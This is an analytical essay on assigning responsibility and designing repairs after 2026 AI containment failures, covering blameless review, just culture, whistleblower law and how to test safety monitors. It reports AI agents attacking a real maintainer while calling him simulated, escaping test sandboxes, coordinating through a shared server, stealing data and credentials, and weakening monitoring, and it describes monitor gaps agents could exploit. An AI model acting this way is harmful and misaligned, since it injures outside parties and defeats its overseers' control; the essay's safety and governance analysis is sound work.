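In AISI's incident, the internet access was deliberate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 still described the people it was attacking as simulated. Anthropic's mistaken statement about internet access was therefore not necessary for this kind of behaviour.

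The AISI researchers restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, the kind that agents use to keep track of long tasks. They added facts to the summary showing that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

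They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, such as that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant meant the maintainer must be an AI. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This suggests bias, because we would expect honest mistakes to support both conclusions, though people may be less likely to notice a bad argument when its conclusion is true.

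Some evidence suggests that the agent sincerely mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Chaos Labs notes that the final version of the malicious code depended on an address inside the cyber range and wouldn't have worked outside it. But earlier versions could have harmed real users. The replays also took place in simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was correct, and its behaviour may not fully carry over to real systems.

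Six of the seven models that the AISI researchers compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it suspected someone was testing its alignment.

Lemieux and Abouzeid usefully warn that "misalignment" is the developer's word and keeps attention on the developer, when platforms and other organisations also failed. But they also attribute such behaviour to failures in the controls around an agent rather than to anything inherent in it, and AISI's results make that hard to accept in full. All the models had internet access, yet the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs aren't independent,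 but internet access alone can't explain the difference.

### Who has to change

The explanation for a failure determines who has to fix it. If the failure is operational, the infrastructure team and the supplier have to change, and the training team can carry on. If it is behavioural, the training team has to change, and the supplier may conclude that its environment was only where the problem appeared. Irregular's finding that there was nothing notable about the models leaves the models' developers with little to do. Anthropic's second account left its training team with more to do than its first did.

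An attack requires both a way out and a model that uses it, so the incidents need not be attributed to only one of these. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. If those rates applied to real tests, replacing Mythos 5 with either newer model would prevent just over 60% of the attacks. A connection test that caught nine in ten wrong settings would prevent 90%, and doing both would prevent about 96%.

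The connection test takes fewer resources and should come first, but it would not have helped at AISI, which wanted the connection open. Safety there depended on limits to what agents could do online and on how the models behaved.

The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the incidents. The monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that its targets were simulated. A security team that treats such incidents as purely operational might install one of these monitors and consider the problem solved.

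## Deciding who is responsible, and for what

Who has to change something and who is responsible for what happened are separate questions. Irregular could correct its network settings without deserving blame for them, and a laboratory can owe a victim money even if none of its staff did anything wrong. People often misunderstand each other when they argue about responsibility because they use the word in different senses.

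### Four senses of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a short story about a drunken sea captain in which "responsible" keeps changing its meaning. For a containment failure it helps to separate four senses, which partly overlap with Hart's:

- causing the event, by doing something that made a difference to whether it happened
- having had the duty to prevent it, because of a job or a rule
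- deserving blame for it, given what the person knew and could do
- owing an account or a remedy to the people it affected

Suppose a laboratory pauses a hacking test on Monday because an agent has made an outside connection that nobody can explain. Before a restart, the laboratory's rules require the head of evaluations to confirm that someone has tested the network, and a second engineer to approve the restart. On Wednesday the network team tells the research director that it has closed one route but hasn't tested the others. The director has promised results to a launch meeting on Friday, so he replies that the testing can wait, and he tells nobody else. The head of evaluations sees a ticket marked "fixed", takes this to mean "tested", and signs. On Thursday evening, the engineer on duty reads the signature, can't find a second engineer, uses an override and restarts the test. Overnight,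 an agent breaks into the server of a small accounting firm.

The engineer caused the break-in, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened that night if she had gone home. The head of evaluations had the duty to make sure someone had tested the network. The director deserves most of the blame, because he knew nobody had tested it, could have postponed the restart, and kept quiet to meet a deadline. The company owes the accounting firm an explanation and the cost of cleaning up, and it would owe both even if all three employees had behaved perfectly.

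These answers depend on small facts. If the ticket had read "one route closed, others untested", the head of evaluations would deserve a good share of the blame too.

A post-incident review can establish who caused the event and who had the duty to prevent it, mostly from logs, messages and job descriptions. Deciding who is to blame requires a judgement about a person, and deciding who owes a remedy may depend on contracts and law. The usual mistake is to assume that whoever caused the event also had the duty to prevent it, deserves the blame and owes the remedy. The engineer's name is in the restart log, so everybody will find her name first.

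### Blameless review

Software companies adopted blameless review to prevent that. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described its process in a 2012 post, reprinted in Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers whose actions contributed to a failure describe what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. In return, Etsy doesn't punish them for it.

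Allspaw argues mainly that when engineers leave out details for fear of a reprimand, managers know less about how people really work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely. He denies that removing this fear frees engineers from responsibility, because they have to give a full account and help design the repairs. Etsy (2016) later published a guide for the people who run these meetings, since the original post contained no practical advice.

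Google's *Postmortem Culture* sets a similar rule for the engineers who keep the company's services running. Reviewers must identify the contributing causes "without indicting any individual or team", and assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. Google also tries to reward candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how one of his releases had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. The audience, which included Google's founders, applauded him, and colleagues awarded him two small bonuses.

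A second Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, makes the larger claim that a truly blameless culture produces more reliable systems. The only evidence it gives is Google's own experience, which is extensive, but the company changed many other things about its systems over the same years.

The theory also has difficulty with people who knowingly take risks. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says accidents happen because people think the accident is impossible, or unconnected with what they are doing, or think the result they want is well worth the risk. Hollnagel denies that accidents happen because people gamble and lose, but people in the last group are gambling by any ordinary definition. The research director thought his launch meeting was worth the risk, and the accounting firm, which bore that risk, had no say in it.

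Assuming that everyone meant well is a good way to begin an interview, but reviewers shouldn't record that assumption as a finding.

### Just culture, applied to the engineer

Just culture is an attempt to preserve candour while still judging conduct. James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, proposed a series of questions about an unsafe act. Did the person intend the harm? Were they drunk or otherwise unfit to work? Did they knowingly break a rule, and if so, could anyone have followed it? Would someone else with the same training and experience probably have done the same thing? Reason borrowed this question, called the substitution test, from the aviation researcher Neil Johnston. The final question is whether the person has a history of unsafe acts.

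The engineer intended no harm and was sober. She knowingly skipped the second approval, but the laboratory puts only one engineer on the evening shift, so nobody could have followed the rule on that shift. If the logs show that engineers used the override in 11 of the last 14 evening restarts, a colleague would probably have done the same, and she would bear little or no blame under Reason's questions.

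Investigators should check who did those 11 restarts, because the figure means much less if two people did them all. They should also ask the substitution question of engineers who haven't heard about the break-in.

A built-in flaw of the substitution test is that everyone on a team passes when a bad habit has spread through the whole team. This may be the right result for the engineer, but it doesn't identify who saw 11 overrides and didn't change the rota or the rule.

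David Marx, who brought just culture into hospitals, sorts conduct into three categories. The engineer's action here could fall into any of them, depending on what she knew and intended.

| What she knew and meant | Marx's category | Response |
|---|---|---|
| She meant to restart a different, harmless test and clicked on the wrong line | Human error | Console her and redesign the screen |
| She used the override because it had always been fine before | Risky habit ("at-risk behaviour") | Coach her and remove the reasons for the habit |
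| She had read the network team's message, understood the danger and restarted anyway | Recklessness | Discipline her |

The accounting firm suffers the same break-in in every row. Marx holds that the response shouldn't depend on the damage, and he is right, since a company that punishes the override only when something goes wrong is punishing bad luck. But the rows differ only in what the engineer was thinking, and she is the best source on that. A fair disciplinary decision therefore depends on her candour, which the prospect of discipline discourages. Records help a little, because the message system may show whether she opened the warning.

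Marx's categories apply to the director as well as to the person at the keyboard, though it's easy to overlook him, and his conduct comes out worse. He had certainly read the message. If he understood what an untested route could lead to, he was reckless. If he thought the network team was being fussy, he had a risky habit of his own.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, objects that somebody has to decide which category an act belongs in, and that the person who calls it reckless usually has more power than the one who did it. Allspaw similarly concedes that management can't work out the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour without the people who do the work.

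Dekker's restorative version of just culture starts from other questions: who has been hurt, what do they need, and whose obligation is it to meet that need? The accounting firm needs money, and it needs to know what the agent read so that it can warn its clients. The head of evaluations needs to hear why the director kept quiet. The engineer may need support, and she probably wants to help with the repairs. The company has to meet most of these needs, but only the director can explain his silence.

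Of the three versions, Dekker's deals best with what a company owes, because it starts with the people who were hurt. It is less convincing about blame. Restoring trust makes sense among colleagues who will keep working together, but the accounting firm never had a relationship with the laboratory and may reasonably prefer damages and a different research director. A laboratory could use Dekker's questions to decide its obligations and Reason's and Marx's to judge its employees' conduct, as long as it judges directors the same way.

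### Why better-led teams recorded more errors

The best-known evidence that fear leads people to hide mistakes comes from Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, had instead expected to find that units with better leadership made fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her paper.

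For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

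Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had *higher* error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.) The correlations were almost the same for the quality of relationships and for how well people thought their unit performed. The second researcher's ranking also matched the error rates closely, except for one unit.

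Edmondson's explanation was that people in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Suppose a punitive unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and an open unit makes 12. If investigators learn of a quarter of the errors in the punitive unit and three-quarters of those in the open one, the records will show 5 errors in the punitive unit and 9 in the open one. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

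Two details support this explanation. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership. If the investigators had looked harder in the friendlier units, they would probably have found more of those reactions too. The link with coaching was also stronger for errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) than for errors that also appeared in the charts (0.31).

However, eight units is a very small sample. A rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rates at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. She also accepts that her data can't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the study doesn't show that open units are safer.

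Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, tested a similar idea on 54 nursing teams. Teams whose members felt safe admitting mistakes reported more treatment errors to their head nurses, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. This fits Edmondson's explanation, because willingness to report raises the number of reported errors and care in avoiding errors lowers it. Teams whose head nurses acted on what they said about safety felt safer admitting mistakes and also gave safety a higher priority.

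Other results are less clear-cut. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* reviews a study of 28 hospital units in which a less punitive response to error went with fewer unintended events. Another review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, found that positive attitudes to safety went with fewer medication errors in four of six studies. Some of those studies relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors occurred, so they have the same problem as Edmondson's.

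*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies and reached no clear conclusion. It describes Leroy's result as the reverse of what Leroy's abstract reports, which makes the evidence look slightly more mixed than it is. In one of the nine studies, the doctors in a cancer department felt safer speaking up than their colleagues did but were less likely to use the reporting system, so feeling safe evidently isn't enough to make people file reports.

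There is moderate evidence that fear keeps errors out of the records, but much weaker evidence that removing fear prevents harm. That is enough reason for an AI laboratory to distrust a team that never reports anything. A manager who rewards the team with the fewest recorded incidents may be rewarding it for not reporting them. Edmondson also told Harvard Magazine that openness is a characteristic of groups of roughly four to twenty people, not of whole organisations, so a company-wide policy of blameless review is little guide to how open any particular team is.

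### Do managers escape?

Critics object that blameless review is convenient for managers. In the invented case, a reviewer could write that "the restart process allowed an untested configuration", recommend a better ticket system and close the investigation. The report would be accurate, but the director would never have to explain his reply to the network team. The people who control budgets and schedules lose nothing under a rule against naming anyone, and they gain the most from it.

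People need protection when they speak candidly about what they did, but a review can still judge duties and decision rights. The engineer should be able to admit that she used the override without fear of losing her job. The review can also state that the director had the power to postpone the launch meeting, knew the network was untested, and left the date unchanged. These findings don't describe his character, and a separate inquiry can decide what follows from them. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes blameless review as a form of "forward-looking accountability", meaning that people have to answer for what they will do next.

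This reply mostly works, but Google's wording makes it harder to use. A cautious reviewer who is not allowed to indict "any individual or team" could hesitate to write that the evaluation team had a duty to test the network and didn't. The rule should distinguish between condemning a team and recording that it didn't do something its job required.

A company also needs to have written down who holds each duty. If nobody had the job of checking the network, reviewers won't find anyone who neglected that duty. Leaving the job unassigned is a serious failure by whoever designed the organisation, usually a senior manager, who should have to answer for it.

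Judging whether managers met their duties will make some of them less candid. The director may bring a lawyer once he realises that his conduct is under review. But his decisions leave more evidence than the reasoning an engineer half remembers from nine in the evening, because he made them by giving other people instructions. The company also gave him his authority on the understanding that others could examine how he used it.

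### When one team does everything

Allspaw distinguishes the "sharp end", where engineers do the work, from the "blunt end", where managers set the conditions. A small AI research team may have no such division. The same four people might promise a result by Friday, build the test environment, and decide whether it is safe to run. Similarly, Merial's site director at Pirbright was also its biological safety officer.

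This weakens most of the methods above. A colleague in the substitution test has the same deadline as the person under review. A researcher who notices a problem can escalate it only to herself and her friends. If she both set the deadline and restarted the test, blameless review could protect her from blame for the deadline as well as for the restart.

Reviewers can separate the roles even when one researcher holds them all. What she typed, saw and assumed belongs to the protected account. She exercised a decision right when she chose the deadline and decided that the environment was safe, and reviewers can judge those decisions as they would a director's. They should explain this division before she starts talking, since she may worry about which parts of the interview are protected.

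It would be better to take the decision to restart a test away from the team and give it to someone who gains nothing from the Friday deadline, even if that person is just a researcher borrowed from another group. If a laboratory restarts 50 paused tests a year and each check takes two hours, the checks take 100 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks. The borrowed researcher will know less about the test, which is a drawback, but their main task is to ask whether anyone has tried the connection, and that takes little expertise.

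After an incident, such a division also makes it easier to find out who decided what. OpenAI's account leaves this unclear for the on-call advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July.

### How companies have assigned fault in public

Public statements about fault tend to explain what caused an event but leave out the duty to prevent it. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed Grok's "white genocide" messages of May 2025 on "an unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning. xAI used the passive voice in the important sentences, saying that the modification "was made" and that the review process "was circumvented".

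Many reports blamed a "rogue employee", a phrase that comes from Grok's reply to a user and doesn't appear in xAI's statement. CNN attributed the phrase to xAI but quoted only the chatbot using it. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) stated that an xAI employee had made the change. Gizmodo was more careful, observing that xAI strongly suggested an insider was responsible but didn't use the language one would expect if it was an employee.

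It is reasonable to infer that an employee changed the prompt, because xAI promised to stop its employees from changing it without review. But the description of that employee as "rogue" came from Grok, and a chatbot's reply is not evidence of what its developer's investigators found. News reports nevertheless presented Grok's account of who was to blame as xAI's.

xAI didn't reveal whether it had disciplined anyone, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted, and it didn't answer CNN's question about this. The company may have been protecting an employee's privacy. But it could have explained which role was responsible for preventing unreviewed changes without naming anybody.

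That omission matters more because something similar had already happened. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that a prompt change in February had shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism as sources of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee. If a company blames an incident on one newcomer, it has less reason to ask why a newcomer could cause it. xAI may have tightened its review after February, but if so, the changes weren't enough to prevent the second incident.

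The May repairs were more useful than the explanation. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks on changes and have staff watch the chatbot's answers around the clock. But The Decoder points out that xAI may have other ways to steer the chatbot, which publishing prompts wouldn't reveal. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed.

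Anthropic gave two different explanations when it accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. The incident shows how the company talks about fault, although it wasn't a containment failure, since people released the code and no AI system gained unauthorized access to anything. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created the tool, wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that such things are "never an individual's fault". He blamed a manual step in the release that Anthropic should have automated better.

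Cherny's explanation is much more informative because one can check later whether Anthropic has automated the manual step. "Human error" describes nearly every accident and gives outsiders nothing to check. Days earlier, the company had also left about 3,000 files open to the public, and BeyondMachines reports that a spokesperson blamed human error for that as well. It also reports that outside programmers found signs of a similar code exposure in February 2025, which Anthropic had not confirmed. If the programmers are right, the manual step may have failed before, and someone had a year to replace it.

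But "never" goes too far, because it would excuse an engineer who published the code on purpose, as well as whoever let the step remain manual. A team can refuse to blame the person who pressed the button and still say who was responsible for the release process.

### Blaming the model

After the incidents of 2026, the AI itself became a new candidate for blame. Forlini's headline described a "rogue AI attack on Hugging Face", Information Age wrote of "rogue agents" and SecurityWeek of a "rogue Claude" incident. The laboratories' explanations also covered their test environments and procedures.

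In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described an older pattern of blame, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control. One of her cases is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, mishandled the aircraft. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the design that had suddenly left them in control.

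The engineer in the invented case is an obvious crumple zone, someone who absorbs blame on the laboratory's behalf, because she touched the system last. If the failure is told as a story about a rogue model, the blame falls on the model instead. This is kinder to the engineer, but it protects the director just as much.

Blaming a model can help explain a failure if the blame is a claim about causes. In AISI's tests, for example, Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than other models with the same internet access.

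The word "rogue" is misleading because it suggests that a model broke away from what its makers had taught it. OpenAI's own transcripts include agents that received rewards in training for going out of bounds. Investigators who attribute a failure to the model should trace it back to the model's training, and from there to the people who chose the tasks, designed the rewards and decided that the results were good enough.

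The other three senses of responsibility apply poorly to a model. A developer can give a model rules, but the model can't hold a post, ask for more staff or refuse to work until someone has tested the network. It has no money to compensate anyone, and its account of its own reasons may be false. Blame can lead a person to explain, apologise or act differently next time, whereas retraining changes a model whether or not anyone blames it.

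In 2004, before today's AI systems existed, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control what it does, and the machine itself isn't a moral agent. There may therefore be nobody we can justly blame for some of the harm it does. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

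Some philosophers deny that the gap is inevitable. Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on how people choose to design them and assign duties for them, not just on whether the software learns. Another reply to Matthias is to judge the earlier decision to use the machine. Someone who releases an animal they can't control is responsible for taking that risk, even if they don't know whom it will bite.

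Separating the four senses narrows the problem further. Even if nobody deserves blame for a surprising act, a company can still have had a duty to contain the system, and it can owe the victim a remedy. Courts have long made people pay for harm from some dangerous activities without proof of carelessness.

The gap therefore affects blame at most, and it closes quickly as people learn. OpenAI's researchers could fairly say they were surprised when an agent first left a note for other agents, but by July the company could no longer use that excuse for another escape.

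Matthias does identify a real problem. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that when a machine does harm, people may still want to punish someone but find no suitable person. They may then punish the wrong person. An investigation that states who had which duties makes this less likely, because it gives the public somebody to question besides the engineer and the model.

### Protecting people who raise warnings

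Blameless review protects people who describe their own mistakes after an event, but someone who reports a colleague or a director, perhaps before anything has happened, needs protection from retaliation. Laboratories can't rely on automatic monitoring to replace such people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services which found that humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

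AI companies have a mixed record on letting staff raise concerns. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from these terms. That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic published a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, in which it promised that staff could anonymously report failures to follow the policy.

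A company that writes such a policy can also change it, and usually investigates complaints about itself. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this. It prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who take a warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the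 company has violated the law's safety requirements.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to raise a warning, and report the warnings to their officers and directors at least every quarter. In court, an employee has to show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the warning.

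These protections are narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents", but not contractors or the staff of an outside testing firm such as Irregular. Under the definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

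Consider the member of the network team who told the director on Wednesday that the routes were untested. If she had gone to the attorney general, she could hardly have claimed that a break-in at an accounting firm would be a catastrophe on that scale. Her better argument would come from the safety framework that SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow. If the laboratory's framework promised a network test before every restart, skipping it might violate the law, and her warning would then qualify. A vague framework would give her much less to rely on. (Another California law protects employees who report suspected violations of law in general, but an untested network isn't obviously one.)

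The laboratory could answer an anonymous warning within the month, as the law requires, and still be too late to stop the agent getting out on Thursday night. For containment, staff also need a right that lets them act sooner, such as permission for any engineer to keep a test paused until someone outside the team has looked at it, with no penalty if the worry proves groundless. Toyota has long let assembly-line workers pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody can solve the problem in time.

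The engineer who pressed restart is in a weaker position than her colleague on the network team. SB 53 might protect her if she reported the director, but it wouldn't prevent the company from disciplining her for using the override. For protection from discipline, she has to trust the company's promise of a blameless review, which she will probably judge by what happened to the last person who admitted a mistake.

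## Turning findings into repairs and deciding when to restart

An engineer who describes her mistake honestly will notice whether anything changes as a result. A review can explain a failure correctly and still achieve nothing if its recommendations are weak or nobody can tell whether they worked.

### From a finding to a tested repair

Every corrective action should address a finding, and any finding without an action should have a written reason. Listing the findings beside their actions exposes improvements that a manager already wanted and attached to the incident, as well as findings that everyone has avoided because the repair would be expensive.

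Reviewers then rank the possible actions, putting those that depend least on people paying attention first. Hospitals learnt this from potassium chloride, a drug that can stop the heart if injected undiluted. Nurses sometimes mistook the concentrated vials for harmless salt solution. Taking the vials off the wards removed the chance of this mistake, which remained when warning labels and training left them within reach. *RCA2*, American guidance for hospital reviews from 2015, sorts actions into stronger, intermediate and weaker ones, and recommends that every review include at least one from the top two groups.

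For a containment failure, the order is roughly:

1. Remove the hazard, for instance by taking away a server that agents can attack.
2. Build a barrier that works whether or not anyone is watching.
3. Install an alarm, which helps only if somebody answers it.
4. Train or remind people.

A barrier is less reliable against an AI agent than against a tired nurse, because the agent may search for a way around it. Where the work allows it, removing the hazard is therefore more valuable in an AI laboratory than in a hospital.

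The action also needs a named owner with the power to carry it out, a deadline, and a rule to follow until then. It needs a test as well, and the laboratory has to decide beforehand what result would count as failure. Checking that all staff have completed a course is not enough, because they can all complete it without anything changing.

On 27 June, on-call staff in the OpenAI case knew that agents were using a server as a message board, and they advised that the hacking test could continue. This table uses that finding as a worked example, with invented posts, dates and thresholds.

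| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Whoever is on call can let a test continue after agents make unauthorised contact with each other |
| Remove the hazard | Give each run its own disposable copy of the software packages, so that agents share nothing they can write to |
| Barrier | Freeze the run automatically when a monitor reports such contact, and let only someone outside the evaluation team release it |
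| Alarm | Page the on-call engineer and show her every earlier alert from the same test |
| Reminder | Ask on-call staff to be more cautious |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| Date | The freeze within 14 days and the separate copies within 60; until the freeze works, no hacking tests at night or at weekends |
| Test | Plant unauthorised contact between harmless agents 20 times, unannounced; the repair fails if any run continues for more than a minute |

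The reminder takes almost no effort, but the next responder would still face the same decision on a Saturday. Separate package copies are the strongest action, but agents might still find somewhere else to meet, so the laboratory would want the freeze as well.

Twenty successful drills are weaker evidence than they sound, because a freeze that failed one time in seven would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. A program can run the drills, so there is little reason to stop at 20. The owner should also count how often people release a frozen run. If they release nearly all of them within seconds, they are not reviewing the runs first, and the freeze no longer works as a barrier.

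### OpenAI's plan of action

Before publishing its plan on 26 August, OpenAI had already taken its strongest step by removing the package server from the environment where its agents run. For the longer term, it promised to run untrusted code inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network isolation and controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. The table matches the main parts of the plan to the findings they address.

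| Action | Finding it answers | Cause addressed | Strength | Date or outside check in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter network isolation | Agents reached the internet through a shared server | Proximate | Barrier | Neither |
| Regular attacks on the sandbox by OpenAI's own models | There is little sign that anyone tried hard to break the rebuilt server | Systemic | Test of a barrier | Neither |
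| Wider monitoring, with notice within 30 minutes | The hacking tests lacked monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere | Systemic | Alarm | Neither |
| A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | The run of 27 June continued | Systemic | Rule | Neither |
| Severity triggers for escalation | Several teams each saw part of the problem | Systemic | Rule | Neither |
| Named decision rights, including who approves a restart | OpenAI has not named who approved the restart of 7 July | Systemic | Rule | Neither |

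Most of the plan rightly goes beyond the faulty server. But its one strong barrier addresses the proximate cause, while the measures for the systemic causes are mostly alarms and rules. OpenAI lists these measures under "Changes made", although it describes several as planned or still in development. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the work, but neither is an outside check.

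Some of the rules were in use before the plan came out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by mid-August the duty to pause applied to evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores) whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

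The duty to pause is the best idea in the plan because it expects staff to stop the run when they can't decide whether an alert is real. On 27 June, the run continued because staff were unsure. However, the duty applies only to likely violations of a "critical security boundary", and OpenAI was still writing the severity triggers that would determine whether agents leaving each other notes would count.

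The time limits are also generous. A run could continue for an hour after the monitor first raised a concern without OpenAI missing either of its 30-minute targets. On 11 July, live credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 26 minutes after the agents first stole internal data from Hugging Face. It would be safer to freeze a run while people look at the alert. OpenAI was working on a similar system, which would end evaluations when the person on call doesn't respond.

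False alarms will also test the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in 10,000 is a real escape, and that the monitor catches 90% of escapes but also flags 0.5% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it will raise about 50 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so roughly one alert in 57 will be real. Responders who have dismissed 56 alerts in a row will be tempted to dismiss the next, so the laboratory needs to check a sample of dismissed alerts.

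### Would the new monitoring have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its expanded monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. The later replay supports this claim about the July breach, but it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI had already adapted the monitor to the July breach.

Suppose a team builds a monitor that catches 30% of new kinds of escape. They test it on the July transcripts and, whenever it misses the attack, adjust it and try again. If each version has an independent 30% chance of catching the attack, the chance that at least one of ten versions catches it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The team will almost certainly end up with a monitor that passes this test but may still miss 70% of new kinds of escape.

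A replay also leaves out much of what can go wrong. A monitor that raised an alert on every run would pass, so the result means little without the rate of false alarms. A replay also doesn't test whether someone would respond to an alert at five in the morning. The July attack produced hundreds of transcripts, but they all come from one incident in which agents copied each other, so they aren't hundreds of independent tests.

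A fair test would work differently:

- OpenAI would fix the monitor's settings before anyone wrote the test cases.
- People who hadn't built the monitor would write the cases, including slow escapes, single agents and agents that never mention their plans.
- They would hide the cases among ordinary hacking tests, so that false alarms counted too.
- The clock would run until the agent had stopped, not until the alert.
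- OpenAI would publish the misses and retire the cases, since its engineers would now know them.

If the monitor caught 90 of 100 such cases, its true detection rate for escapes of that kind would probably be between about 82% and 95%.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to study its monitoring. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* gives their estimate that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If escapes were equally common in the rest, a monitor that caught 90% of escapes in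 the eligible traffic would have caught between 68% and 85% of all escapes.

The researchers studied the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded it since. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose the redactions. These terms were worse than those of the Hugging Face inquiry.

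Agents can also weaken monitoring systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two agents that did so during coding tasks in October. However, Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) relays an OpenAI researcher's clarification that the monitoring was in code the agents were editing and was not monitoring them.

### Anthropic's repairs

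Anthropic's measures were mostly pauses. In its post of 31 August, the company described halting external cyber evaluations, pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moving staff to security work. A halt is the strongest kind of action while it lasts, because an evaluation that isn't running can't breach containment, but any longer-term benefit depends on what changes before the tests resume.

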